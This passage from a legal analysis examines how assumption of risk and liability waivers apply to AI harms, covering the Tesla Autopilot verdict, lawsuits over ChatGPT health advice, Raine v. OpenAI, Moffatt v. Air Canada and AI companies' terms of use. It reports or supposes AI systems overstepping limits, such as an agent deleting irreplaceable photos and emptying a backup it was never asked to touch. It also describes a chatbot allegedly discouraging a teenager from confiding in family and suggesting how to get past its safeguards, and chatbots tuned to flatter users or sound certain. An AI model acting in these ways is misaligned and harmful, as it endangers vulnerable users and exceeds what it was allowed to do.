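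The California judges did not extend this to every statute because the state's general duty to take ordinary care is itself in a statute. A rule that no waiver can excuse a breach of any statute would therefore abolish negligence waivers.

### One gym waiver from start to finish

Suppose a woman of 30 joins a gym in California and signs a one-page form. It releases the gym from all claims for injuries on its premises or equipment, "including claims caused by the gym's negligence". Three months later, a worn cable that the gym should have replaced snaps on a weight machine and breaks her wrist.

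The injured gym member is an adult who had a chance to read the form, so she agreed to it. The form mentions negligence in plain words and covers equipment. California's lower courts have repeatedly held that a gym is not an essential service. She therefore recovers nothing from the gym unless it was worse than careless, although different rules govern any claim that the machine was a defective product. Small changes to the facts can reverse that result.

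| Change | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The form mentions only "the risks of exercise" | She can sue | A reader could think it left negligence claims alone |
| The gym's van hits her in the street | She can sue | The form covers premises and equipment |
| Staff had reported the fraying cable for weeks and the manager kept the machine in use | A jury may decide | This could be gross negligence |
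| She slips on algae that the gym let grow by its pool, in breach of the health code | She can sue over the breach, but not for ordinary negligence | A California appeal court split a similar claim this way in 2006 |
| The gym is in New York | She can sue | The 1976 law voids the waiver |
| The gym is in Connecticut | She can probably sue | The reasoning in Hanks's case fits a gym that controls its machines |
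| No cable snaps, and she strains her back lifting a sensible weight | She recovers nothing | This is an inherent risk, so the gym does not need the waiver |

Even where she can sue, she has to prove her case. If she had used the machine despite an out-of-order sign, a jury could also reduce her award for comparative fault.

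## Does using an AI system count as accepting its risks?

Suppose an AI company had no signed form like the gym's, and could only show that the injured person had typed a question into a chatbot or switched on a car's steering assistant. It could argue either that the danger was inherent in the activity, so it owed no duty to prevent it, or that this particular user knew of the danger and went ahead. Stein argues that choosing to use AI cannot amount to accepting every risk that comes with it. But she thinks companies can most easily show a voluntary choice when people use AI privately, since nobody made them try the product. The dispute is then mostly about which risks they accepted.

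### Is a false answer like a mogul?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, using patterns learned from a huge amount of writing. This basic process does not check sentences against the facts, and a false answer can read as smoothly as a true one. A company could therefore argue that errors are an inherent risk of using a chatbot, as moguls are of skiing.

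This argument faces a problem in California because the inherent-risk rule covers sport and active recreation, which the bumper-car decision distinguished from work and daily transport. Asking a chatbot about a rash or a tax form is not recreation, though playing a text adventure with one comes closer.

Even where the rule applies, the result depends on how the court describes the risk. The risk that some answers will be false is probably inherent in a chatbot that takes questions on any subject, since the only sure way to prevent false answers is to refuse nearly everything. The risk that it will give a child's dose ten times too high is different, because the company could have reduced that risk and still offered a chatbot, just as a ski resort can pad a lift tower and still run the lift. The company could have tested the model on dosing questions, connected it to a drug reference, trained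 it to flag uncertain answers, or had it send people to a pharmacist.

A chatbot that declines all medical questions fails the person with no doctor nearby who would have got a correct answer. Ordinary negligence law already accounts for that kind of trade-off, which might persuade a jury that the company was careful but is no reason to rule that the company had no duty to be careful. A company also may not add to an inherent risk. Tuning a chatbot to sound certain, or to agree with whatever users believe, would make ordinary errors more dangerous than they need to be.

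A no-duty ruling would also bind everyone. Simons (2002) notes in *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* that courts judge people's taste for risk collectively under such rules, but one plaintiff at a time under the traditional defence. Collective judgment does little harm in baseball, where almost every spectator knows about foul balls. But a ruling that false answers are inherent in chatbots would defeat the claim of someone who had no idea that chatbots make things up, and such people are probably more common than spectators who don't know about foul balls.

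### What would the user have chosen?

Simons thinks the traditional defence compares the wrong things. Someone facing a danger that a careless defendant has created seems to have two options, but there should have been three:

1. Stay out of the activity.
2. Take part, with the extra danger.
3. Take part without the extra danger.

The traditional defence bars a claim by anyone who knowingly chooses to face a risk rather than avoid the activity. Simons objects that the defendant's carelessness removed a third option, which was to do the activity without the added risk. He uses a 1959 New Jersey case in which a rink had made its ice too hard and slippery. A skater noticed, kept skating and fell. He preferred bad ice to going home, but he would very likely have preferred good ice to either, so his decision to stay is a poor reason to excuse the rink.

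Suppose he had belonged to an extreme sports club that went looking for slippery ice. He would have turned down the good ice if the rink had offered it, so he can't fairly complain that it didn't. Simons calls this full preference, and gives the everyday example of a passenger who urges the driver to speed. The preference need not be sensible.

A skier who picks a marked expert run wants it to be steep, and a flatter slope would suit her less. Nobody who asks a chatbot for a safe dose wants a wrong one. The user may well prefer a chatbot that makes mistakes to no chatbot, but that doesn't mean she prefers it to one that answers correctly. Simons quotes a similar point from William Prosser, who wrote the leading American treatise on injury law. A pedestrian who carelessly steps into speeding traffic has not consented to the drivers' carelessness. Instead, Prosser wrote, "he is insisting that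 they shall" take care.

A user who asks for fewer safeguards is a harder case. Many people find refusals and warnings irritating, and some would choose a less protected version even if a safer one were available. Simons discusses a worker who removes the guard from a machine because it gets in the way, and accepts that this worker fully prefers the risk. He would still favour at least partial compensation. The maker may be able to design a guard that doesn't get in the way, and courts tend to protect people from impulsive decisions to disable safety features. He thinks most states would allow some recovery if the maker could reasonably have foreseen the removal. An AI company that lets users turn off safeguards would find it hard to argue that it didn't foresee them doing so.

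Simons's test also requires the person to appreciate the extra risk that the carelessness created and to want the option that contains it. Someone who tells a chatbot to drop the disclaimers and be blunt has not asked for untested answers.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, found the idea attractive but declined to adopt it, citing the lack of any court that had expressly relied on it and the risk that a narrow defence would expand into the broad one again. Sugarman argued that the idea is unnecessary because the causation requirement already covers such cases. If an expert hang glider would have refused a safety cage anyway, the maker's failure to offer one didn't cause his injury.

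Simons answers with an example of two Floppers side by side, one of which has malfunctioned and runs at double speed. A rider picks the fast one because it looks like more fun. A careful park would have shut it down, so the park's carelessness caused his fall, and only his preference explains why he should lose. The reply works, though it covers few real accidents. Proof is a more practical problem, since a court has to decide whether someone would have chosen an option that never existed. Simons calls adopting the defence "a very close question" and thinks its main value may lie in showing what is wrong with the broad version. It does that well for AI, where ordinary use is evidence of little more than that the user preferred the product to nothing.

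He would also consider a defence where the victim insists on a relationship the defendant could have refused, as when a stranded motorist asks a drunk driver for a lift. The nearest AI equivalent might be someone who pleads for early access to a tool the company has said is not ready.

### Most users or almost none

Stein warns that the defence could be read too broadly or too narrowly. On a broad reading, a company could argue that the injured person was an eager early adopter who could have used something else and knew, as everyone does, that new technology carries risks. Most injured AI users would then recover nothing. On a narrow reading, the company would have to prove that someone with no training in computing fully appreciated the dangers of a system whose workings are opaque even to experts, which almost no company could do.

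Whether using an AI system counts as accepting its risks depends on how specifically a court describes the known risk. Nearly anyone who uses a chatbot could learn that it makes mistakes, but almost nobody could know in advance which mistake it will make about their medicine. The traditional defence requires knowledge of the nature and extent of the danger, so requiring users to know the specific risk is closer to current law. Users shouldn't need technical understanding, though. Stein distinguishes knowing a technology's risks from being able to explain the technology, and most drivers know the risks of driving but could not explain an engine.

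She would keep the defence but use it sparingly, because of the incentives it creates. A company that hopes to use it has a reason to explain its product's dangers properly. But if courts look only at what each user actually knew, people can enjoy a new technology while staying ignorant of risks that others understand. She would therefore judge users with special knowledge by what they actually knew, and everyone else by what a reasonable person would have known and appreciated.

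Neither incentive depends on this defence, because companies already face liability for failing to warn, and comparative fault already reduces the award of a user who was careless about an obvious danger. Stein replies that some injuries come from foolhardiness instead of carelessness. But if the defence uses a reasonable-person test and bars recovery completely, a user who merely should have known of the danger could recover nothing, whereas comparative fault would only have reduced the award.

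Her own history of the motor car also counts against the idea that familiarity will make the defence fit AI better. In the 1920s Wisconsin's courts treated car passengers as guests who accepted the driver's known failings. A 1929 decision held that a woman had assumed the risk of the driver falling asleep, because she knew he had driven a long way the day before and had slept too little. People had three more decades to get used to cars, but in 1962 the state's highest court abandoned the defence, largely because drivers now had insurance. Not every state followed, but in Wisconsin who could bear the cost mattered more than how well passengers understood the danger.

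Chamberlain (2026), in *Risks Not Assumed*, takes the opposite side, arguing that AI harms fall outside the doctrine altogether. Modern AI is so new, Chamberlain argues, that many people are not fully aware of its dangers. The harms also don't fit the doctrine's purposes or established limits, so applying it here would turn it back into the harmful rule it used to be. Chamberlain does not oppose developing AI and accepts that developers have other ways to limit their liability.

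This is the better view of the usual case, in which someone asks for help and gets a harmful error, but it goes too far as a rule for all AI harms. Someone who spars with an AI-controlled boxing robot for fun has accepted the risk of being punched. The point about awareness will also weaken as people learn more about AI's risks. Chamberlain's argument from the doctrine's purposes should last longer, because knowledge alone was never enough. Lamson knew the hatchet rack was dangerous, and legislatures still later rejected the rule that defeated his claim.

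### Defective products

The traditional defence is even narrower when the claim is that an AI product was defective, because many courts apply it only to a user who discovered the defect and then unreasonably kept using the product.

Courts have required that the user knew of the specific defect, not only that the product was dangerous. Stein cites a 2015 federal case in which the maker of a medical filter could not use the defence without evidence that the patient had discovered the filter's defective condition. In 1987 Nebraska's highest court reached the same result for a man injured by a machine called the Monster, because he hadn't known that its hydraulic system was deficient. The user must also have made a real choice to take the risk. An Illinois court held in 1978 that a momentary lapse of attention at a meat slicer was not such a choice.

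Imagine that the chatbot in an app for managing prescriptions misreads a label and tells a man to take twice the right dose, which makes him ill. If a court treats the app as a product, the defence might work as follows.

| What the man knew and did | Does the defence succeed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| He knew that chatbots make mistakes, and took the dose | No | He had not discovered this defect |
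| He could have checked the bottle but didn't | No | Failing to look is not discovering |
| He saw that the bottle gave half the dose, asked the chatbot again and believed its reassurance | Uncertain | A jury would have to decide whether believing it was unreasonable |
| His pharmacist told him the app was wrong and dangerous, and he took the dose anyway | Probably | He knew of the defect and the danger and had no good reason to go on |

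The situation in the third row is new because a chatbot, unlike a hatchet rack, can talk its user out of a correct suspicion of danger. In states that have merged secondary assumption of risk into comparative fault, the man in the last row would have his award reduced but might not lose all of it.

Stein expects the defence to come up most often in claims about missing warnings, because an AI product can work within its design and still behave in ways nobody anticipated. Those claims are themselves weakened by the fact that people seldom read the warnings they already have. But a warning doesn't always satisfy the maker's duty. The Restatement (Third) generally requires a reasonable safer design rather than a warning that leaves much of the danger in place, partly because users may not pay attention. A line under the text box saying that answers may be wrong would not excuse a company that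 could reasonably have fixed the dosing errors.

### A car that steers itself

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls the car's speed. He was also pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles an hour, above Autopilot's limit of 45 on that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and badly injuring him.

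McGee's state of mind shows how hard it is to say which risks a user has accepted. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he knew the car could not drive itself, even on Autopilot, and that he had to watch for stop signs. In three months of ownership he received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing on Autopilot. Yet he testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The car detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian but did not sound an alert or brake.

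If McGee had been hurt and had sued Tesla, the traditional defence would have been arguable. He knew he had to watch the road, and he had ignored repeated warnings. But he did not know that the car might drive straight into a parked vehicle it had detected, and reaching for a dropped phone looks more like a lapse than a considered choice. Full preference also gives a mixed result. His habit of resetting the system suggests he would have refused a version that locked him out, but no driver would prefer a version that gives no warning before a crash.

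None of this mattered in the actual case because McGee was not suing. The plaintiffs were Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon, and neither victim had chosen to use Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes it as the first such case with a third-party victim. Tesla blamed the driver. Judge Beth Bloom let the design and warning claims go to a jury, including the theory that Autopilot should not have worked on a road it wasn't designed for. She dismissed the manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation claims, as EVMagz reported.

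In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to Expert Institute. Tesla's share was $42.57 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had admitted he was wrong to be distracted and had settled separately. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported.

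Tesla then argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries and that it had no duty to warn. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Carrier Management (2026). Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the appeal court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the net compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share, that limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also filed a brief against the verdict that month, and its *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) then listed the appeal as pending.

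The jury held the company partly responsible for the accident even though the user was plainly careless and had been warned many times, but its verdict was not a ruling on assumption of risk. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee might have been looking at his phone even without Autopilot. If McGee had sued over his own injuries and a jury had split the blame the same way, he would have recovered at most a third of his loss, and in many states nothing.

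### Health advice

Two suits filed in California in 2026 concern people who acted on what ChatGPT told them about their health. A Florida pastor alleges that it gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, which led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (a blockage of the arteries in the lungs), according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In the other suit, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy who died that year allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication, in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. These are allegations, and OpenAI can contest both what the chatbot wrote and whether it caused the harm.

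On the facts alleged, the argument that these users accepted the risks looks weak. A person who reduces the dose of a medicine may know that tapering can cause seizures, but the claim concerns the risk of a bad schedule. The pastor's delay also suggests that he did not appreciate the danger, since someone who knew how serious his symptoms were would have had little reason to wait.

OpenAI might find a better argument in medical malpractice law. According to a Maryland decision that Stein cites, doctors can generally use assumption of risk as a defense only when a patient refuses the treatment they suggest or chooses an unconventional one. A company could say that consulting a chatbot instead of a doctor is an unconventional choice. That would be persuasive if a doctor had told the patient to keep taking the tablets and she had followed the chatbot anyway. If she had no such advice to reject,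 she only asked a question and believed the answer, and the company should get at most a reduction in damages for comparative fault.

### A companion chatbot

Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, are the closest thing in AI to the Flopper, because what attracts people to them may also hurt them. A lonely man may want a companion who is always available, never disagrees and never breaks character to suggest that he call a friend. A company could offer a version with less of these qualities, and he might sincerely refuse it. In that case he fully prefers the risk, which is one of Simons's three options.

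Denying compensation seems fair if the harm is that the user spends too many evenings with the chatbot, but much less fair if the chatbot encourages him to hurt himself. Attachment is part of what he came for, but encouragement to self-harm is not, just as being thrown off was not part of riding the mechanical horses. A company can also try to prevent that encouragement without ending the companionship.

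Simons also limits his rule. He thinks courts rightly disregard the immature preferences of children drawn to a dangerous place to play. He notes that when the defendant's duty is to protect someone from injuring himself, often neither that person's fault nor his "consent" should affect recovery. It is debatable whether AI companion companies owe that duty. The case for it is strongest when the company's own monitoring has flagged a user in danger, as the Raines allege happened with ChatGPT. If a court finds such a duty, it would make little sense to let the user's wish for an agreeable companion cancel it.

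### An agent that does the wrong thing

An AI agent carries out tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. Suppose a woman asks one to free up space on her computer and it deletes the only copies of her family photographs. She chose to delegate the task, and she probably knew agents make mistakes.

But delegation is a reason for the company to take more care. The bumper-car decision left roller coaster operators under a stricter standard because riders hand over control, and the woman handed over control of her files. The obvious safer option is an agent that asks before doing anything it cannot undo. That would still be an agent, so it is hard to call the loss an inherent risk of using one.

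California's AB 316 (*Artificial intelligence*) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It bars only that argument, so a company could still argue that the user accepted the risk. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* advises companies to keep records of testing, monitoring and human oversight as evidence of reasonable care.

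Similar records could help with the problem of proof in Simons's theory. Suppose the agent does ask before every deletion, and the woman turns that off after a clear explanation because she is tired of clicking. The company then has a log showing that she chose the risky option while the safer one was on the screen. The log is far better evidence of a preference than anything the New Jersey rink could have produced. It would support a defence for deletions the agent would otherwise have asked about, provided the explanation made clear that they might be permanent. The defence would not extend to the agent emptying her online backup, which she had never asked it to touch.

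## What do AI companies' terms ask users to accept, and what have courts made of them?

A log of someone switching off a safeguard is good evidence of that one choice. But AI companies rely far more on their terms of use, which few people read and which cover everything a customer does with the service. The terms combine waivers with several other kinds of clause, and each kind has a different effect in court.

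### What the clauses do

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January, require users to accept that any use of ChatGPT's output is "at your sole risk". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) use similar wording for everything its chatbot Claude produces and any task Claude carries out for the user. ConductAtlas, an archive of online terms, captured the same version of Anthropic's terms in October 2026. Microsoft (2025) tells users that its Copilot chatbot is "for entertainment purposes only", that they use it at their own risk, and that they should not rely on it for important advice.

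That last phrase is odd in terms that call Copilot a "personal AI companion" and have sections on shopping and on tasks Copilot performs for users. Microsoft has since confirmed that the wording needs updating, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*. An entertainment business would find it easier to defend a waiver, since California courts enforce waivers for gyms and motor races, but a judge would look at what people use Copilot for, not at Microsoft's label.

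OpenAI and Anthropic also provide their services "as is". This warranty disclaimer removes promises about quality that the law would otherwise read into a sale, such as the promise that a product is fit for its ordinary purpose. It can defeat a claim that the company broke one of those promises, but not, by itself, a claim that the company was careless.

Other clauses restrict how people may use the products. OpenAI forbids using output about a person to make medical, credit or employment decisions about them, and requires users to check output for accuracy before using or sharing it. Anthropic forbids relying on Claude to buy or sell securities. A company can cite these rules to argue that an injured user misused the product, though people often ask a chatbot a question because they cannot check the answer.

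The clauses about who pays for losses vary more. A damage cap limits what the company pays if it loses a case. An indemnity is the user's promise to repay the company for certain losses, including the cost of claims other people bring.

| Service | Most a user can recover | Who indemnifies the company | Where US disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The greater of $100 or 12 months' fees | Businesses only | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days |
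| Claude | The greater of $100 or six months' fees | Every user | Courts in San Francisco |
| Copilot | One month's fee, or $10 if the service is free | Every user | Arbitration |
| Character.AI | The greater of $100 or the amount paid | Every user | Arbitration, with a 30-day opt-out |

The Copilot cap comes from the 2025 version of the Microsoft Services Agreement, which Copilot's terms incorporate. Microsoft (2026) replaced that version on 30 September. The entries for Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, follow a summary by Terms.Law. The summary also describes a release of "any and all losses", and ConductAtlas recorded wording that extends this release to injury and death.

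Google is harder to compare because its general terms cover Gemini and its other products together. The 2024 version left Google liable for gross negligence, required only business users to indemnify the company and sent American disputes to California courts. A separate cap limits the damages developers who build on Gemini can recover to what they paid in the previous 12 months, according to ConductAtlas' *$100 Aggregate Liability Cap*. A developer who paid nothing could therefore recover nothing.

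The caps are tiny compared with the losses from a serious injury. If OpenAI's cap applied to the heater fire, the user could recover at most $100 of the $70,000 if they used the free service, or $240 if they had paid $20 a month for a year.

Whether a liability cap applies depends first on its wording, and OpenAI's is weaker than Anthropic's. Anthropic's terms expressly exclude liability for negligence and strict liability, and for both direct and indirect losses. OpenAI's terms exclude indirect losses and cap its total liability "under these terms", but never mention negligence. A user could reasonably read that cap as covering a dispute over a subscription but not a physical injury. California courts do not require the word "negligence", but they do require a clear intention to exclude liability for it, and they interpret ambiguous wording against the business that wrote it.

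### Six services compared

European consumers often see different versions of these documents. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied the terms that six services offered consumers in the European Union: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, France's Le Chat and China's DeepSeek. They archived 21 documents in the versions available on 6 November 2025. Four researchers, working in pairs, answered 59 questions about each service.

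None of the six companies' terms described the features a customer would get or gave any assurance about accuracy or stability. All six companies disclaimed warranties, reserved the right to change the service without notice, and made users responsible for ensuring that outputs met the company's rules, without explaining how. All could suspend or close the account of a user who broke the rules.

The paper's best argument is that users have less control than the company over what a model produces. The company alone trained the model, and it adds its own hidden instructions, called a system prompt, to the user's message. The user can change only the message. Making the user solely answerable for the result therefore puts the risk on the party less able to reduce it. Vermont's judges objected to ski resort waivers for much the same reason.

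Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, a clause is unfair if it breaches good faith and creates a significant imbalance that harms the consumer. Pandit and colleagues call most of the clauses they found "potentially unfair" and ask regulators to investigate. They are firmer about DeepSeek, which applied only Chinese law to European customers.

The study is good evidence of what companies write, but weaker evidence of what users lose. Most of the disclaimers apply only as far as the law allows, so a clause that appears to exclude all liability may have little effect in a European court. The study also left out advertising and the warnings on the chat screen. The terms do seem hard to interpret, since the two people who read each service's terms disagreed in 86 cases, about a quarter of the answers, before a colleague familiar with legal documents settled them.

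### How a click becomes a contract

These clauses do not bind a user who never agreed to them. To decide whether a user agreed to online terms, American courts generally ask whether the company gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and whether the user then did something that clearly signalled agreement. The user does not need to have read the terms.

The safest design for a company is a box that the user must tick beside a link to the terms. Character.AI used one in July 2023. By August 2024 it had replaced the box with a line of text near the "Join" or "Continue" button, saying that anyone who continued agreed to the terms. A court filing attached to *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), a mother's statement to a US Senate subcommittee, includes screenshots of both. Character.AI cited decisions enforcing both designs, but the line of text leaves more room for dispute about size, colour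 and placement.

In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a federal appeal court refused to enforce terms that a website had mentioned in tiny grey type near a large green button. The link's colour did not mark it as a link, and nothing told users that pressing the button meant agreeing to the terms. The same court had refused in 2014 to hold Kevin Nguyen to the terms of the bookseller Barnes & Noble. A link to them was on every page, close to the buttons he used to buy two tablets, but the site never asked him to agree to anything.

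Nguyen's case is a problem for AI companies that treat use as agreement. Microsoft's terms apply even to people who use Copilot without logging in. Someone who opens the page, types a question about a medicine and acts on the answer may have done nothing a court would recognise as accepting a contract. The company is much better placed to enforce its terms against someone who created an account on a clear sign-up screen.

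### Arbitration moves a claim

An arbitration clause sends a user's claim to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. The arbitrator applies the same negligence law and can award the same kinds of damages, so the user with the burnt house could still win $70,000 if the arbitrator did not enforce the cap.

OpenAI's arbitration clause requires both sides to spend 60 days trying to settle before either can start an arbitration. Small claims can go to court instead. If at least 25 people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company hears them in batches of up to 50. Users also give up class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. This matters most when each loss is too small to justify a separate case.

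A more important question is who decides whether the waiver is valid. Character.AI's clause sends every issue to the arbitrator, including whether the agreement is enforceable. The US Supreme Court held in 2010 that judges must respect such a provision unless the plaintiff challenges it specifically. OpenAI's clause instead leaves disputes about enforceability to the courts in San Francisco. When an arbitrator decides, the ruling is usually private and binds nobody else, which probably helps explain why so few judges have considered AI companies' terms. Arbitration can also stall, as A.F. says happened when Character.AI demanded it and then declined to take part.

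### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known dispute over OpenAI's terms is in open court, despite the company's arbitration clause. Matthew and Maria Raine allege that their son Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, that he was soon confiding in it about suicidal thoughts, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice relaxed its instructions on self-harm before Adam's death, so that ChatGPT would continue such conversations instead of refusing them.

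The amendment could help the family overcome any waiver. If a jury found that OpenAI knowingly weakened a protection for people in danger, the family could argue that this was gross negligence or worse, which a waiver usually cannot excuse.

OpenAI's answer of November 2025 relies on its terms in several ways, including to argue that Adam misused ChatGPT by breaking its rules on age and self-harm and its ban on getting around safeguards. This argument is hard to win outright because, under California's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that bans a use has evidently foreseen it. Misuse could still reduce an award under comparative fault. The family also alleges that ChatGPT suggested how Adam could get past its safeguards.

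The phrase "at your sole risk" and the clause limiting OpenAI's liability come closest to a waiver. The current terms took effect after Adam's death, so the court would have to apply the earlier version, which contained the same phrase. The court would also have to decide what legal effect a 16-year-old's agreement had. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam to seek help does not depend on a contract, because it concerns what OpenAI did.

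The family's lawyer replied that the company had no explanation for what ChatGPT wrote in the last hours of Adam's life.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the terms bar any of these claims. One reason is that Judge Stephen Murphy, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (3 February 2026), agreed to bring 12 suits against OpenAI before one judge and paused them until that judge was chosen. The pause stopped further challenges to the pleadings, which might have led to an early ruling on the terms.

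OpenAI supported coordination, and Matthew Raine opposed it. The Judicial Council, which runs the state's courts, then ordered it, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. The group's lawyers represent the plaintiffs, so it is reporting on its own litigation. The proceeding, JCCP 5431, is not a class action, and each family keeps its own claim. But according to the petition for coordination, OpenAI would raise the same defences in every case, so a single decision on the terms could affect them all.

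### Disclaimers as evidence

A disclaimer can help a company even against someone who never agreed to it. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise the lawsuit from a web link, and it had first replied that it could not open the link. Riehl had the real document and knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. He found within about an hour and a half that the claim was false, and he never published it.

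In May 2025 a Georgia trial judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI in Walters's defamation suit without a trial. Walters was not the user, so no waiver could have bound him. The warnings still mattered because defamation requires a statement that a reasonable reader would take as fact, and she held that a reasonable reader would not have done so in these circumstances. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been at fault, and Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual loss.

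Because each of those grounds was enough on its own, the case is only modest support for disclaimers. The outcome also depended on an unusually well-informed reader. Someone who had no other document to check, and who received the same false story without the message about the link, would be a much better witness for a future plaintiff.

The result was different in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow refunds after travel.

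Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have followed the link, and that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments. It found that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

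Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant ones. The decision therefore does not settle whether a well-drafted waiver would have worked, and it binds no other court. The decision does show why a correct statement elsewhere is a poor substitute for a correct answer. Moffatt asked a company about its own policy, which the company could easily have checked, whereas Riehl asked a general-purpose chatbot about a document it had just said it could not open.

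### Would a chatbot's waiver pass the hospital test?

A California judge who reached the waiver in an AI company's terms would turn to the six features of the *Tunkl* hospital case. Two clearly point against the company. ChatGPT is open to almost anyone aged 13 or over, and its waiver is a standard form that doesn't let customers pay a reasonable extra fee for protection against negligence. A more expensive subscription raises the liability cap by the amount of the fee, which is not comparable to the $50 option in Jones's skydiving contract.

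The business also looks suitable for public regulation, and California already has a law on companion chatbots. The plaintiffs complain in their petition that chatbots have almost no oversight, but that doesn't count against this factor, which depends on whether the public thinks a business should be regulated.

The second factor, whether the service is a practical necessity, is much less certain. Wide use doesn't make a service a necessity, as gyms show, so ChatGPT's user numbers don't settle the question. According to the petition filed with the Superior Court of California, it had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, 67.7 million of them in the United States. OpenAI would also point out that it tells people not to use ChatGPT in place of professional advice. The case for necessity is strongest for someone who has no affordable doctor or lawyer, or whose employer requires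 the tool.

Whether AI companies have a bargaining advantage under *Tunkl* is also uncertain, because the advantage has to come from the service being essential. Users can switch to a competitor, as Jones could have gone to another skydiving company, but the six-service study suggests they would find much the same disclaimers there. The similarity is of limited help to a plaintiff, since California courts have enforced gym waivers without asking whether a rival gym offered better terms.

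The sixth factor, control, depends on what the chatbot is doing. The company controls how an answer is produced, but the reader can close the page or decide not to act on it, whereas a sedated patient cannot stop a surgeon. A user whose agent deletes files or spends money is much closer to the patient's position, especially if the agent acts without asking first.

Because one contract covers all of these uses, a judge would have to decide whether to assess the service as a whole or only the use that caused the injury. If the judge assessed only the use, a waiver would probably survive a claim by an adult who followed bad advice about a hobby, but would be at serious risk of failing against someone who relied on the chatbot for medical help because there was nobody else to ask. If the judge assessed the whole service, a general-purpose chatbot would be a close case, and past decisions on gyms,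 day-care centres and boat berths give no reliable way to predict the outcome.

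## Which harms can a consumer contract not sign away?

In most of the United States, a company cannot use a contract to defeat a claim that its defective product physically injured a consumer, so an injured user may never have to argue that a chatbot is as necessary as a hospital to escape a waiver. European and British law protect people more widely. The protection is much weaker when the loss is only money or the customer is a business.

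### Defective products and personal injury

In May 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth in New Jersey as a Mother's Day present for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery the steering failed while she was driving, and the car hit a brick wall. A warranty in small print on the back of the purchase form covered the replacement of defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles and excluded every other warranty. The manufacturer, Chrysler, and the dealer argued that this meant they owed nothing for her injuries.

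In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held this exclusion void. The car makers' trade association had written the warranty, and its members made nearly all American cars, so a buyer would find the same terms at other dealers. The court also let Helen sue, although she had signed nothing. AI companies' terms are similarly alike. Such similarity was central to the Henningsens' case, but it does little to help a user under California's hospital test.

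Section 18 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) made this approach a general rule. Under that rule, disclaimers, limits on remedies and waivers do not bar or reduce a valid claim that a new product harmed a person. The Restatement is not itself law, but courts have widely reached the same result for consumers. In 1993, for example, a California appeals court held that a skier's signed rental form did not bar his claim that his ski bindings were defective products.

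The Restatement's commentary presumes that ordinary consumers have too little information and bargaining power to give up these rights fairly. It leaves open whether well-informed consumers with powerful representatives could trade some rights for a real benefit. Members of a union that negotiated the terms of an AI tool for them might be in this group, but someone who clicked "Continue" on a sign-up screen would not.

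A second rule comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods. The Code generally lets buyers and sellers limit damages, but section 2-719(3) makes a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods "prima facie unconscionable". A court presumes that such a limit is unfair unless the seller shows otherwise. Limits on damages for commercial losses carry no such presumption. If the Code applied to ChatGPT, a court would presume that the $100 cap was unfair for a user's burns, but not for a company's lost sales. Judges disagree about how far the Code covers software, especially software that customers use online without getting a copy.

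### Unconscionability

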